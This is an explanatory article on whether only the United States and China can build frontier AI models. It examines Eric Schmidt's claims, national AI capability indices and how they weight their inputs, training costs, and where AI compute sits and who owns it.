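# US–China rivalry over artificial intelligence, and which countries can compete at the frontier

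## Why is AI described as a contest between the United States and China?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many officials, technologists and analysts believe that no other country can join them, and that the contest between the two will shape economic and military power. Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, briefly made this case to a Stanford University class in 2024. His version is a useful starting point because he named conditions that can be checked.

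Stanford's School of Engineering posted the recording in August 2024, as Shibu reported for *Entrepreneur*, though Schmidt's remarks about the war in Ukraine suggest that he spoke in the spring. Asked about China, he said that very few companies "can play this game", then corrected "companies" to "countries". According to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, he named four conditions: a lot of money, a lot of talent, strong education and a willingness to win. He said that the United States and China met them. As for other countries, he said, "I don't know. Maybe." He expected the two to battle for "knowledge supremacy" within his listeners' lifetimes.

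Schmidt did not define "knowledge supremacy", but he came closest to explaining it at Harvard that November. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reports his argument that systems matching or surpassing human abilities could work as "AI scientists". The first country to have them would gain a profound advantage, he said, because even a lead of a few months could grow. On that reading, knowledge supremacy is a lasting lead in producing and using knowledge with AI.

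At Stanford a student also asked about the countries in the middle. Schmidt gave each a sentence or two and no figures:

- India was the "big swing state". Its best AI researchers leave for the United States, and it lacks comparable training facilities.
- Japan and South Korea were "clearly in our camp", which is a judgement about allegiance and leaves open what they could build.
- Taiwan made amazing hardware and terrible software.
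- Europe suffered from Brussels, whose rules he had spent ten years fighting. France had a chance, because President Macron was fighting them too. He did not see Germany getting there, and the rest of Europe was too small.

Poorer countries would have to find a partner. He also estimated that the United States led China by a couple of years in AI, a gap he expected to widen, and by roughly ten years in the most advanced chips because of the US ban on selling Nvidia's best processors to China.

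All of these claims date from 2024, and Schmidt soon moved away from some of them. By November he was saying that the United States had fallen behind, and that Chinese firms had assembled enough chips "to pull it off". He had forecast at Stanford that the US lead would widen, but his later estimates had it narrowing. ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he put the gap at less than six months, down from his estimate of one to two years a year earlier. He repeated a figure of about six months in October, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026).

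He also has interests in the matter. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and which recommended large public spending on it. He told the Stanford class that he invests in more or less everything in AI because he cannot tell who will win. His holdings, he said, include Mistral, the leading French developer, which bears on his verdict on France. EPIC, an American privacy group, reported that the government withheld all 38 pages of his financial disclosure as a commissioner. A CNBC investigation, relayed by Slashdot, found that he was investing in AI start-ups while he ran the commission; his spokesperson replied that he had followed every rule. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, added that he was warning Washington about China's AI industry while seeking personal and business connections with it. These interests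 do not make him wrong about what frontier AI requires, but they give more reason to discount his calls for public money.

The video was taken down within days at Schmidt's request. Royle (2024) reported in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt apologizes for remote-work rant against old employer* that Schmidt apologized only for his comments about working hours at Google.

### How the two-country claim took shape

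The pairing of the United States and China is fairly recent. In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a Belfer Center essay published in August 2020, Schmidt and Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of US–China relations, recall that as late as 2015 American technology companies ranked their Chinese competitors in the third tier, alongside German and French ones. They date the change to 2016, when a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, a defeat that Chinese leaders took much as Americans had taken Sputnik.

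In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan. The planners acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and wrote that the supply of top talent fell far short of demand. They measured these gaps against "developed countries" in general rather than a single rival.

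American writers did much to frame AI as a contest between two countries. In November 2017 Schmidt told a Washington security conference that China would soon overtake the United States, a warning Galeon (2017) reported in *The US is losing to China in the AI race*. Allison and Schmidt made the argument at greater length in their 2020 essay. They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" and forecast that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years before China caught up and quickly passed it.

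Their evidence now looks dated. It was mostly about mobile payments, face recognition, speech recognition, drones, patents and the number of computer science graduates. They wrote that China's great asset was data from 1.4 billion people, and that brain power mattered more than computing power. But they gave China the advantage only if the next decade depended on applying known methods, and thought the United States would have it if breakthroughs mattered more. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 was much closer to a breakthrough.

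The commission's final report followed in 2021. In its opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that their country was not prepared to compete, and that it must win the part of the AI competition that was intensifying its rivalry with China. They also worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would have the resources for the biggest breakthroughs, because these needed rapidly growing amounts of computing power and data. This is an early version of the Stanford claim. But they also described AI as often open-source and spreading fast, so they expected a few companies and states to dominate the most advanced AI while less advanced AI became widely available.

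Between 2020 and 2024, Schmidt's conclusion stayed the same, but his main reason for it changed from data and numbers of people to money and machines. This could mean the conclusion is strong, since several arguments support the same two countries. It could equally mean that he reached the conclusion before finding the reasons. Either way, the current argument depends on how frontier models are made.

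### How a frontier model is made

Developers first need chips. Most use graphics processors from the American company Nvidia, which carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. They install tens of thousands of these processors in data centres and link them with very fast connections. When a student asked Schmidt whether many ordinary laptops could do the job together, he said that the speed of moving data between memory and processors sets the limit, so the job needs something like a supercomputer. This processing power, and by extension the stock of chips that supplies it, is usually called compute.

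Developers next gather data, including text from the web and books, computer code, and images. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In a training run, software has the model predict the next fragment of a passage, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, human ratings, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. In 2024, Schmidt estimated that the whole cycle took eighteen months, split evenly between preparation, training, and this last stage of fine-tuning.

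President Biden's 2023 order on AI gives an idea of the scale. It required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Schmidt says his circle of advisers proposed and chose arbitrarily. One Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. At that rate, it would take about 3,000 years to reach the threshold. A cluster of 30,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would take about three months.

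Companies need compute to train an AI model and again for every answer it gives. A country's stock of chips therefore limits both the models its companies can train and the number of people they can serve.

The American companies that do this at or near the frontier are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and the Chinese companies are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Their rankings change quickly. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after four American companies released newer models.

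Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access through a website or a programming interface, so they can cut a customer off. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own chips and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. These open-weight models are often called "open source", although many developers do not publish the training data. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known Chinese example. Later that year, the investor Anjney Midha said open-source AI was China's game, according to *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* (Nolan, 2025). In May 2026, Schmidt complained that China's open models put the technology largely outside the control of the United States or anyone else.

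Open-weight models complicate the claim that AI is a contest between two countries, because a government with modest means can run a model close to the frontier even if it could never have trained one.

### What would "supremacy" consist of?

Schmidt is not alone in leaving "supremacy" vague. Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race*, a study for the Middle East Institute in Washington, complained that the United States pursues AI supremacy without an explicit idea of what it means, so its policy tends to lag behind new developments. Writers use the word to mean at least four different things.

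The simplest way to lead in AI is to have the best model. Rankings and tests can determine who has it, but the lead may last only months. A lead in compute is more durable, since data centres and chip factories take years to build, but chips alone do not make a good model. *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025) describes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, yet neither is considered a leader in models.

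Supremacy can also mean the widest use, at home or abroad. Schmidt meant this when he told the Hoover Institution in a 2021 interview that the fight was now over "global platform dominance" and that the country controlling the platform would collect the returns. Five years later he predicted that most countries would use Chinese models. Finally, supremacy can mean the power a country gains from using AI, in output, weapons or scientific discovery. This sense, which includes knowledge supremacy, is the hardest of the four to observe, partly because scholars disagree about how a technological lead turns into power.

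Different countries can hold these leads at the same time, which is one reason why some analysts dislike the word "race". Carchidi and Soliman set out the dispute through two of them. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security compares the competition to the US–Soviet space race. Micah Musser, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in 2023 that China's economy leans on manufacturing, that chatbots offer it less, and that people should stop calling it a race. The question was still open enough in June 2026 to fill a podcast, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race"?*

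Carchidi and Soliman define AI supremacy as having the greatest ability, relative to other states, to manage the whole chain from basic research through commercial products and military uses to influence over AI across borders. This definition is useful because it includes how AI is used. But they don't weight the stages, so the definition can't be used to determine who is ahead when one country has better models and the other has wider adoption.

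The Stanford argument has a similar gap. Schmidt's four conditions are for building the best model, but the prize he described is power gained from knowledge. To connect the two, he must also assume that the country with the best model will make the most of it, and that others cannot do nearly as well with a model that is slightly worse or borrowed. By December 2025 he doubted the first assumption himself, writing that America's greatest risk was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era".

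## What does a country need to compete, and how do analysts measure it?

Schmidt's four conditions (money, talent, education and a willingness to win) are one of several such lists. Analysts have been writing these lists since about 2018, and they disagree largely because different kinds of AI were succeeding when each one wrote.

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China and now invests in Chinese AI companies, listed four things a country needs to compete in AI in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*: abundant data, hungry entrepreneurs, AI scientists and supportive policy. He thought that researchers had already made the great discoveries and that whoever applied them fastest would do best in the coming years. On that view, a country with many competent engineers, phone users and ruthless start-ups could beat a country with the best scientists. Lee left out compute, which was reasonable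 for the products he had in mind, because systems that recognise faces or recommend videos need far less of it than frontier models do.

Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University and later a White House adviser on AI, named only data, algorithms and compute in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020). These are the parts of a machine-learning system, so his list explains what a developer needs better than what a country needs. It covers people mainly as the source of algorithms. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) keeps data and compute, replaces algorithms with talent, and adds institutions, the organisations that turn a technology into something a company or an army can use. Neither list includes capital or energy.

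The fullest list of what a country needs to build models comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026) compares countries on capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. It has no category for institutions or for will. The nearest thing is its count of sovereign wealth and public pension funds, which measures what a government could spend on large AI bets if it chose to. Norway, for example, has the largest such fund in the world but no frontier developer.

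Schmidt did not list compute or energy among his conditions, though according to the summary in Scraps from the Loft, he said that leading companies need capital and energy. He presumably counted compute and energy under money. His talent and education conditions overlap, since education produces talent. Will is his own addition and the hardest to check, because anyone can claim after a country fails that it lacked will.

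Some analysts define the contest differently and so list different requirements for competing. In *The U.S., China, and Artificial Intelligence Competition Factors*, a 2021 monograph for a US Air Force research institute, Sullivan asks who will set the world's norms for AI and compares the two countries on values, cohesion, influence and legitimacy. These factors don't help a country train a model, but they might matter a good deal in persuading other countries to adopt one.

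### Why compute and energy became more important

In 2018 companies trained many of their best-known AI products on examples from their own users, so a country with a billion people online seemed to have an advantage. Frontier language models, however, are first trained on text that anyone can collect from the web, and developers differ more in how much text they can process than in how much they can collect. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's errors fell along a smooth curve as they added compute, data and parameters. Companies could then estimate how much a larger training run would improve a model, and they began to pay for larger runs.

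In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A government can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than it can stop the spread of a dataset or a published method, so compute also became the input that one country could deny another.

Energy then became important too, because chips need power and companies were running far more of them. Lang and colleagues report that Google's monthly volume of AI processing for users grew about fifty-fold in a year, and that Japan and the United States have both had delays in opening new data centres. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts (cited in 毛 2026, *斯坦福《2026人工智能指数报告》*).

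Counting energy among the things a country needs to compete tends to improve China's position. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) describes an index from a research institute under China's science ministry that names energy supply as a new variable in AI development. The institute reports that data centres account for about 0.72 per cent of China's generating capacity, a lower share than in the United States, and that the Chinese grid has relatively ample room for more.

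Developers still need data, but they increasingly need particular kinds. *The Weakest Link*, an analysis by the American advocacy group ARI, says the later stages of training require millions of curated examples and solved problems. ARI thinks China may have the overall advantage in data, partly because American companies faced at least 47 copyright lawsuits over training data when the analysis was written, compared with about five in China. It also concedes that American platforms collect data from nearly every country, so a country's population is a poor guide to the data its developers can use.

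### Can strength in one input replace another?

None of these lists establishes how the conditions combine, and different ways of combining them can reverse a ranking. Suppose two countries have the following invented scores out of ten.

| | Compute | Capital | Talent | Will | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 6.25 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Country B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.2 | 5 |

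The average puts A ahead, because each extra point of capital makes up for a missing point of talent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives the two countries nearly equal scores. It allows some compensation but penalises imbalance. The minimum puts B well ahead, because it assumes that the scarcest input sets the limit and any surplus elsewhere is wasted.

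All three belong to one family, the power mean:

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the x's are a country's scores, n is the number of scores, and p reflects how easily one input can replace another. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Economists use nearly the same formula to describe how labour and machinery combine in production.

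The choice of rule also changes what a government should do. Raising A's capital from 9 to 10 would increase its average by 0.25, and so would raising its talent from 2 to 3. Under the geometric mean, the extra point of talent would raise A's score about four times as much as the extra point of capital, and under the minimum, the extra capital would not raise it at all.

ARI takes the strictest position, that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". It argues that without energy the chips cannot run, without data a model has nothing to learn from, and without talent nobody can build anything. This is true, but it only covers the case where a country has none of an input, and a geometric mean also falls to zero in that case. Scoring a country by its weakest input depends on the much stronger claim that a country with a little talent gains nothing from more chips.

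Taking the minimum also requires scores that are comparable across inputs. WITSA (2026), a technology industry trade body, found that entrepreneurship had the lowest average score of the seven capabilities in its index, at 30.6, compared with 62.8 for data. It concluded that entrepreneurship is both the scarcest capability and the one that most determines an economy's standing. But the two scores come from different indicators on different scales, so entrepreneurship's lower score doesn't necessarily make it the tighter constraint.

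How well one input can make up for a shortage of another seems to depend on whether someone will sell the missing one. A country with money can hire researchers, and ARI mentions alleged bonuses of up to $100 million for the most sought-after. It can also buy chips, but only if the US government allows it to have them. Skill can make up for some missing hardware. Lang and colleagues find that the best Chinese models have kept up with the leading American ones despite limited access to the best chips.

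The Chinese institute reports that leading Chinese models are on average 30.4 per cent more efficient than American ones. It measures efficiency by dividing a model's score on an intelligence index by the compute used to train it. This ratio favours smaller training runs because scores rise much more slowly than compute, so part of the advantage may only reflect Chinese developers having less hardware.

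The effect of a shortage also depends on the time frame. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models AI capacity as a system in which each shortage prompts investment that takes time to have an effect. A country strong in chips can grow quickly until it runs short of water or electricity, and then has to wait for new supply. It can postpone that limit by using foreign models, infrastructure or staff. The model is qualitative and has not yet been tested with data. Still, it suggests a reasonable compromise in which the scarcest input matters most over a year or two, but over a decade a rich country can correct many of its shortages unless another government is working to prevent it.

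### How the indices choose and weigh their indicators

Several organisations turn lists like these into scores. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, built one of the first, the AI Potential Index, in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). It covered four areas: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. Ding scored each area by a country's share of the world total on one to three indicators, then averaged the four scores equally. The United States scored 33 and China 17, at a time when many commentators were saying that China had caught up.

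Ding's figures also show how much the averaging rule matters, because scoring each country by its lowest component makes the result very sensitive to one badly chosen indicator. He measured data by the number of mobile phone users alone, which gave China 20 per cent of the world total and the United States 5.5. China's lowest component was hardware, at about 5.8. If he had used the minimum instead of the average, the two countries would have been almost level, and the United States would have appeared to be limited by having too few phone users.

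Later indices have many more indicators. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stanford index that used 42 indicators in eight groups to compare 36 countries. The groups include research, the economy, infrastructure, diversity, public opinion, and policy and governance. For policy and governance, the Stanford team suggests counting AI laws and mentions of AI in legislatures. A panel of experts helped set the default weights, which users can change. The team gave responsible AI a lower weight because data on it was scarce. This is sensible, but it means the weights reflect the availability of data as well as importance. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and cut the number of indicators.

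The Global AI Index is produced by Tortoise Media, a British news company, and now appears under the name of *The Observer*, a newspaper Tortoise bought. The 2025 edition covers 93 countries with 108 indicators, according to Taiwan News. The indicators fall under implementation (talent, infrastructure and operating environment), innovation (research and development) and investment (commercial ecosystem and government strategy). Security Informed reported that Tortoise's 2024 edition combined measures of a country's total capacity with measures relative to its population and economy.

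Lang and colleagues use 19 indicators and do not divide any national total by population or GDP, because they think competition in supplying AI is largely a matter of scale. On most indicators, the leading country scores 1 and the others score in proportion. A country's score in each of the six categories is the plain average of its indicator scores, except in the data category. There they multiply the number of mobile-broadband subscriptions by affordability, so that a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on the other. They don't explain why they treat only data this way.

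The method of scaling also affects the result. Stanford uses min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100. If three countries invest $100 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion, they score 100, 11 and 0 on Stanford's method and 1, 0.2 and 0.1 on BCG's. On both, a leader that increases its lead can lower other countries' scores even if their investment is growing.

Two of BCG's choices affect how it measures the US–China gap. First, it counts the average capability of a country's frontier models as part of intellectual property, so its conditions for success partly measure success itself. Second, it measures compute by total data-centre capacity and a score for access to advanced chips, because comparable figures for AI data centres are not available. China has about three-fifths of America's data-centre capacity, but a footnote cites an estimate that America has eight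 times as much AI computing power as China. BCG's measure therefore probably makes China look much closer than it is.

*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) assesses how much of the AI supply chain 12 countries and blocs control, covering energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals. It considers both autonomy, meaning control over AI capabilities, and resilience, meaning the ability to keep them going through a shock. It sorts countries into tiers, from fully sovereign to largely dependent. The Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index also examines how much of the supply chain a country controls.

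### Where the rankings disagree

The indices nearly all put the United States first and China second. Below that they have little in common.

| | Global AI Index 2025, per Taiwan News | Stanford's tool, 2025, per Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* | Sovereignty tier 2026, per Mulani |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 1st | Fully sovereign |
| China | 2nd | 2nd | Fully sovereign |
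| United Kingdom | 4th | 5th | Beginning to reduce dependence |
| South Korea | 5th | 4th | Partially sovereign |
| India | 17th | 3rd | Not assessed |

Singapore comes third on the Global AI Index, but Mulani puts it in the lowest tier, with Israel and Australia. These judgements are compatible because Singapore has a great deal of AI activity for its size but depends on others for most of what that activity requires. A high score relative to population does not imply that a country will build the best models. When Stanford's team adjusts for population, Luxembourg comes first with 46.84 points, while Singapore has 43.72 and the United States has 27.29, according to Aigazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score*.

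Taiwan shows the opposite problem. It ranks only 16th on the Global AI Index, held back by talent and a thin commercial sector, although its company TSMC makes virtually every advanced AI chip. An index that adds up many kinds of activity tends to underweight a single capability that no one else has. Mulani's approach works better here because it focuses on chokepoints such as TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the machines used to print the most advanced chips.

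Small differences in score deserve little attention. On Stanford's tool, South Korea is fourth with 17.24 and Canada, several places lower, has 15.56, so a modest change of weights could reorder the countries between them. Changes over time are equally unreliable. Republic World's *India Jumps to 3rd Spot in Global AI Rankings* (2025) reports that India rose from seventh place in a single year, but TechRepublic's *Stanford Report* reproduces the previous edition's list, which had India fourth. Stanford's team probably recalculated the earlier year after revising its indicators, in which case much of India's jump came from the change in method.

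The indices differ even on the gap between the two leaders. Stanford's tool scores the United States at 78.60 and China at 36.95, while the Chinese institute scores them at 78.44 and 60.49. The institute also finds that the gap narrowed from 22 points for 2023 to 18 for 2025, and *The Observer* also reports that China is catching up fast. Aigazine, describing Stanford's results, reports that the gap is growing. The institute's results call for caution because it answers to a government that wants to be seen catching up, but its choice of indicators could produce the difference without any manipulation. Separate indices don't measure the same quantity, so it makes no sense to average their scores or ask which is correct.

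The United States can fall out of the top ranks when an index uses different criteria. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece, ranks countries by how well they use AI in factories, ports, power systems and similar settings. It places China first, South Korea second and Sweden third, with the United States outside the top eight.

### Why a high rank need not mean a frontier model

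Most countries near the top of these tables are not trying to build a frontier model. Chatham House, the British policy institute, concludes from its review of national AI strategies that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. Singapore's high rank reflects success at other goals. It wants better public services, and its SEA-LION project builds models that handle Southeast Asian languages well.

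National totals also don't show how concentrated frontier work is. A single company trains each frontier model, usually on one very large cluster of chips. A country with ten laboratories of 3,000 chips each would have the same total as a country with one laboratory of 30,000, and roughly the same score, but none of the ten could complete the large laboratory's training run nearly as quickly. Totals for researchers and money have the same problem when these are spread across many universities and start-ups.

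Clancy and Naugle propose a more direct measure. They would count a country's total computing power for AI and the number of frontier models it can field in each generation, then the share of each that it controls itself. This avoids most arguments about weighting, and a country could not improve its ranking by passing AI laws or opening degree courses. The drawback is that it describes countries already at the frontier. For a country that has not yet tried, such as a Gulf state with money and power but few researchers, an analyst still has to judge whether it could acquire what it lacks, and how quickly.

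## How much money and computing power does the frontier take, and who has it?

Money is the first of Schmidt's four conditions and the easiest to quantify. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, has broken down what three developers spent in 2025. The figures for Anthropic, the American developer, come from press reports. The two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

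| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | (counted under staff) | 27% | 15% |

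Developing a model takes more than the training run that produces the finished version. Developers also try out ideas on smaller models, abandon runs that fail, and test and fine-tune the models that work. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as its final run. They also found that research staff's pay, including shares, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of four well-known models, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent.

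The cost of serving users is different because it rises with sales. Z.ai spent very little on it, presumably because it sold so little.

Spending has grown sharply since then. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than its entire spending in 2025, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. A billion-dollar training run is now a small part of a leading developer's budget.

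Both companies rent most of their chips, so someone else has to build the data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, with another $0.9 billion a year to operate it. OpenAI was renting 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At that price, owning the same capacity would cost a country about $72 billion up front.

### How fast training costs have grown

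Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training 41 AI models, each of which was among the ten that had used the most computing when it was released. Because chips remain useful after a training run ends, they counted only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. By this measure, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Training costs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

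It is hard to tell whether costs have stayed on that path. Using Epoch's data up to July 2026, Poleg finds in *Old/New* that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. That is roughly a doubling each year and implies a run of about $400 million. The true figure is probably higher, because developers publish less than they used to. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no training-compute figure, according to Our World in Data.

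The highest estimate in that database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. This is more than nine times the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. The cluster of 30,000 H100s that could reach the threshold in about three months would need two and a half years to train GPT-6 Astra.

Costs may also rise faster than 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Cottier and colleagues assume that a dollar buys about 38 per cent more computing each year. If both trends continued, costs would grow by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.38, or about 3.6, each year. This may be a little high, because the 38 per cent leaves out the money developers have saved by training with less precise numbers.

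Small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal after three years. Starting from a $1 billion run in 2027:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs rise 2.4 times a year | $1 billion | $2.4 billion | $5.8 billion | $14 billion |
| Costs rise 3.5 times a year | $1 billion | $3.5 billion | $12 billion | $43 billion |

Poland, for comparison, has an economy that produces about $1 trillion a year, and it spends roughly $15 billion of that on public and private research and development. The cheaper 2030 run would cost nearly as much as all of that research and development, and the more expensive one almost three times as much, or more than 4 per cent of Poland's GDP.

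The hardware would be a bigger obstacle. Under the depreciation rule that Cottier and colleagues use, a three-month run uses up about 8 per cent of a cluster's value. A $14 billion run would need a cluster worth about $170 billion, and a $43 billion run would need one worth more than $500 billion. Poland could rent instead, but Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high as those from their own method.

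These sums also give reason to doubt that costs will keep rising so quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. A single $500 billion cluster would take more than half of that spending.

Leading developers have so far expanded faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and their compute quadrupled each year while the total tripled, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total. To keep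 quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Investors could lose patience sooner. Epoch calculated in June 2026 that the largest American data-centre owners would soon spend more on construction and equipment than their businesses brought in. But in August, after studying Anthropic's plans, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate constraint. Even if spending grew more slowly, progress would continue, because chips would keep improving and developers would keep the ones they had. The slowdown would make it easier for other countries to approach the frontier, though they would still start far behind.

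### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share seems to be rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. 何 also reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number. Its share of computing power is much lower because it relies more on weaker chips.

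Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same processing power. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch's figures for each country's share still held, China would have had about 2 million of them. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. Countries other than the United States and China would together have had about 3.6 million, but divided among dozens of states and hundreds of owners.

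Epoch makes these national estimates mainly from customs records. As 何 explains, factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so researchers can track shipments from there. Epoch then adds estimates for chips made and used in the same country, which in China are mostly Huawei's.

Customs records can be wrong or incomplete. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz treats the mismatch as a possible sign of smuggling. If so, China's true share of computing power would be somewhat higher than an official count.

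An older method adds up the known clusters of chips. Epoch's count in May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters of the total and China 15 per cent. The later figure of 10 per cent comes from a different method, so it doesn't show that China's share fell. The count also depends on what owners disclose, and the Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that the Chinese figures are lower bounds. Another list covers only very large sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that of the 60 or so largest, some still under construction, only three are in China. Such sites matter for the largest training runs, but these 60 or so hold only about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute.

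### Who owns them

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own most of these chips. Together they held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch. Analysts call such companies hyperscalers because they build computing systems that can expand to an enormous size.

This 71 per cent is based on who owns the chips, so it is a different measure from the 72 per cent located in the United States. Some American-owned chips are abroad, and some of the chips in the United States belong to other companies.

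Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips, starting from sales. For Nvidia, Epoch divides the company's reported quarterly revenue among chip models, then uses prices to estimate how many of each it sold. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. It then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch runs this calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle result and a range.

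In *AI chip sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips, which few outsiders study. Buyers also need time to install chips, so of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps only 12 to 16 million were in use.

The unit is imperfect because it compares chips by their peak speed on one kind of arithmetic, while memory and connections also affect how well they serve users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

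Counting AI chips by location, owner or user can give different results. Suppose Microsoft runs a data centre in Ireland and rents it to OpenAI. The chips would be attributed to Ireland in a count based on customs data, to Microsoft in a count by owner, and to OpenAI in a count by user. Ireland can tax the building, regulate it or refuse it more electricity, while the US government can put legal pressure on Microsoft, and OpenAI decides what to train. In their *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) similarly distinguish activities on a country's territory from those of companies based there, and warn that neither amounts to government control.

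The distinction matters most for countries that hope to become important by hosting data centres. American companies are due to help operate a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, so it could greatly increase the share of computing power located in the Emirates without giving an Emirati developer much more to train with. Chinese companies, by contrast, have rented chips in foreign data centres, and those chips are not included in China's total whether the count is based on customs data or ownership.

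### Investment and revenue

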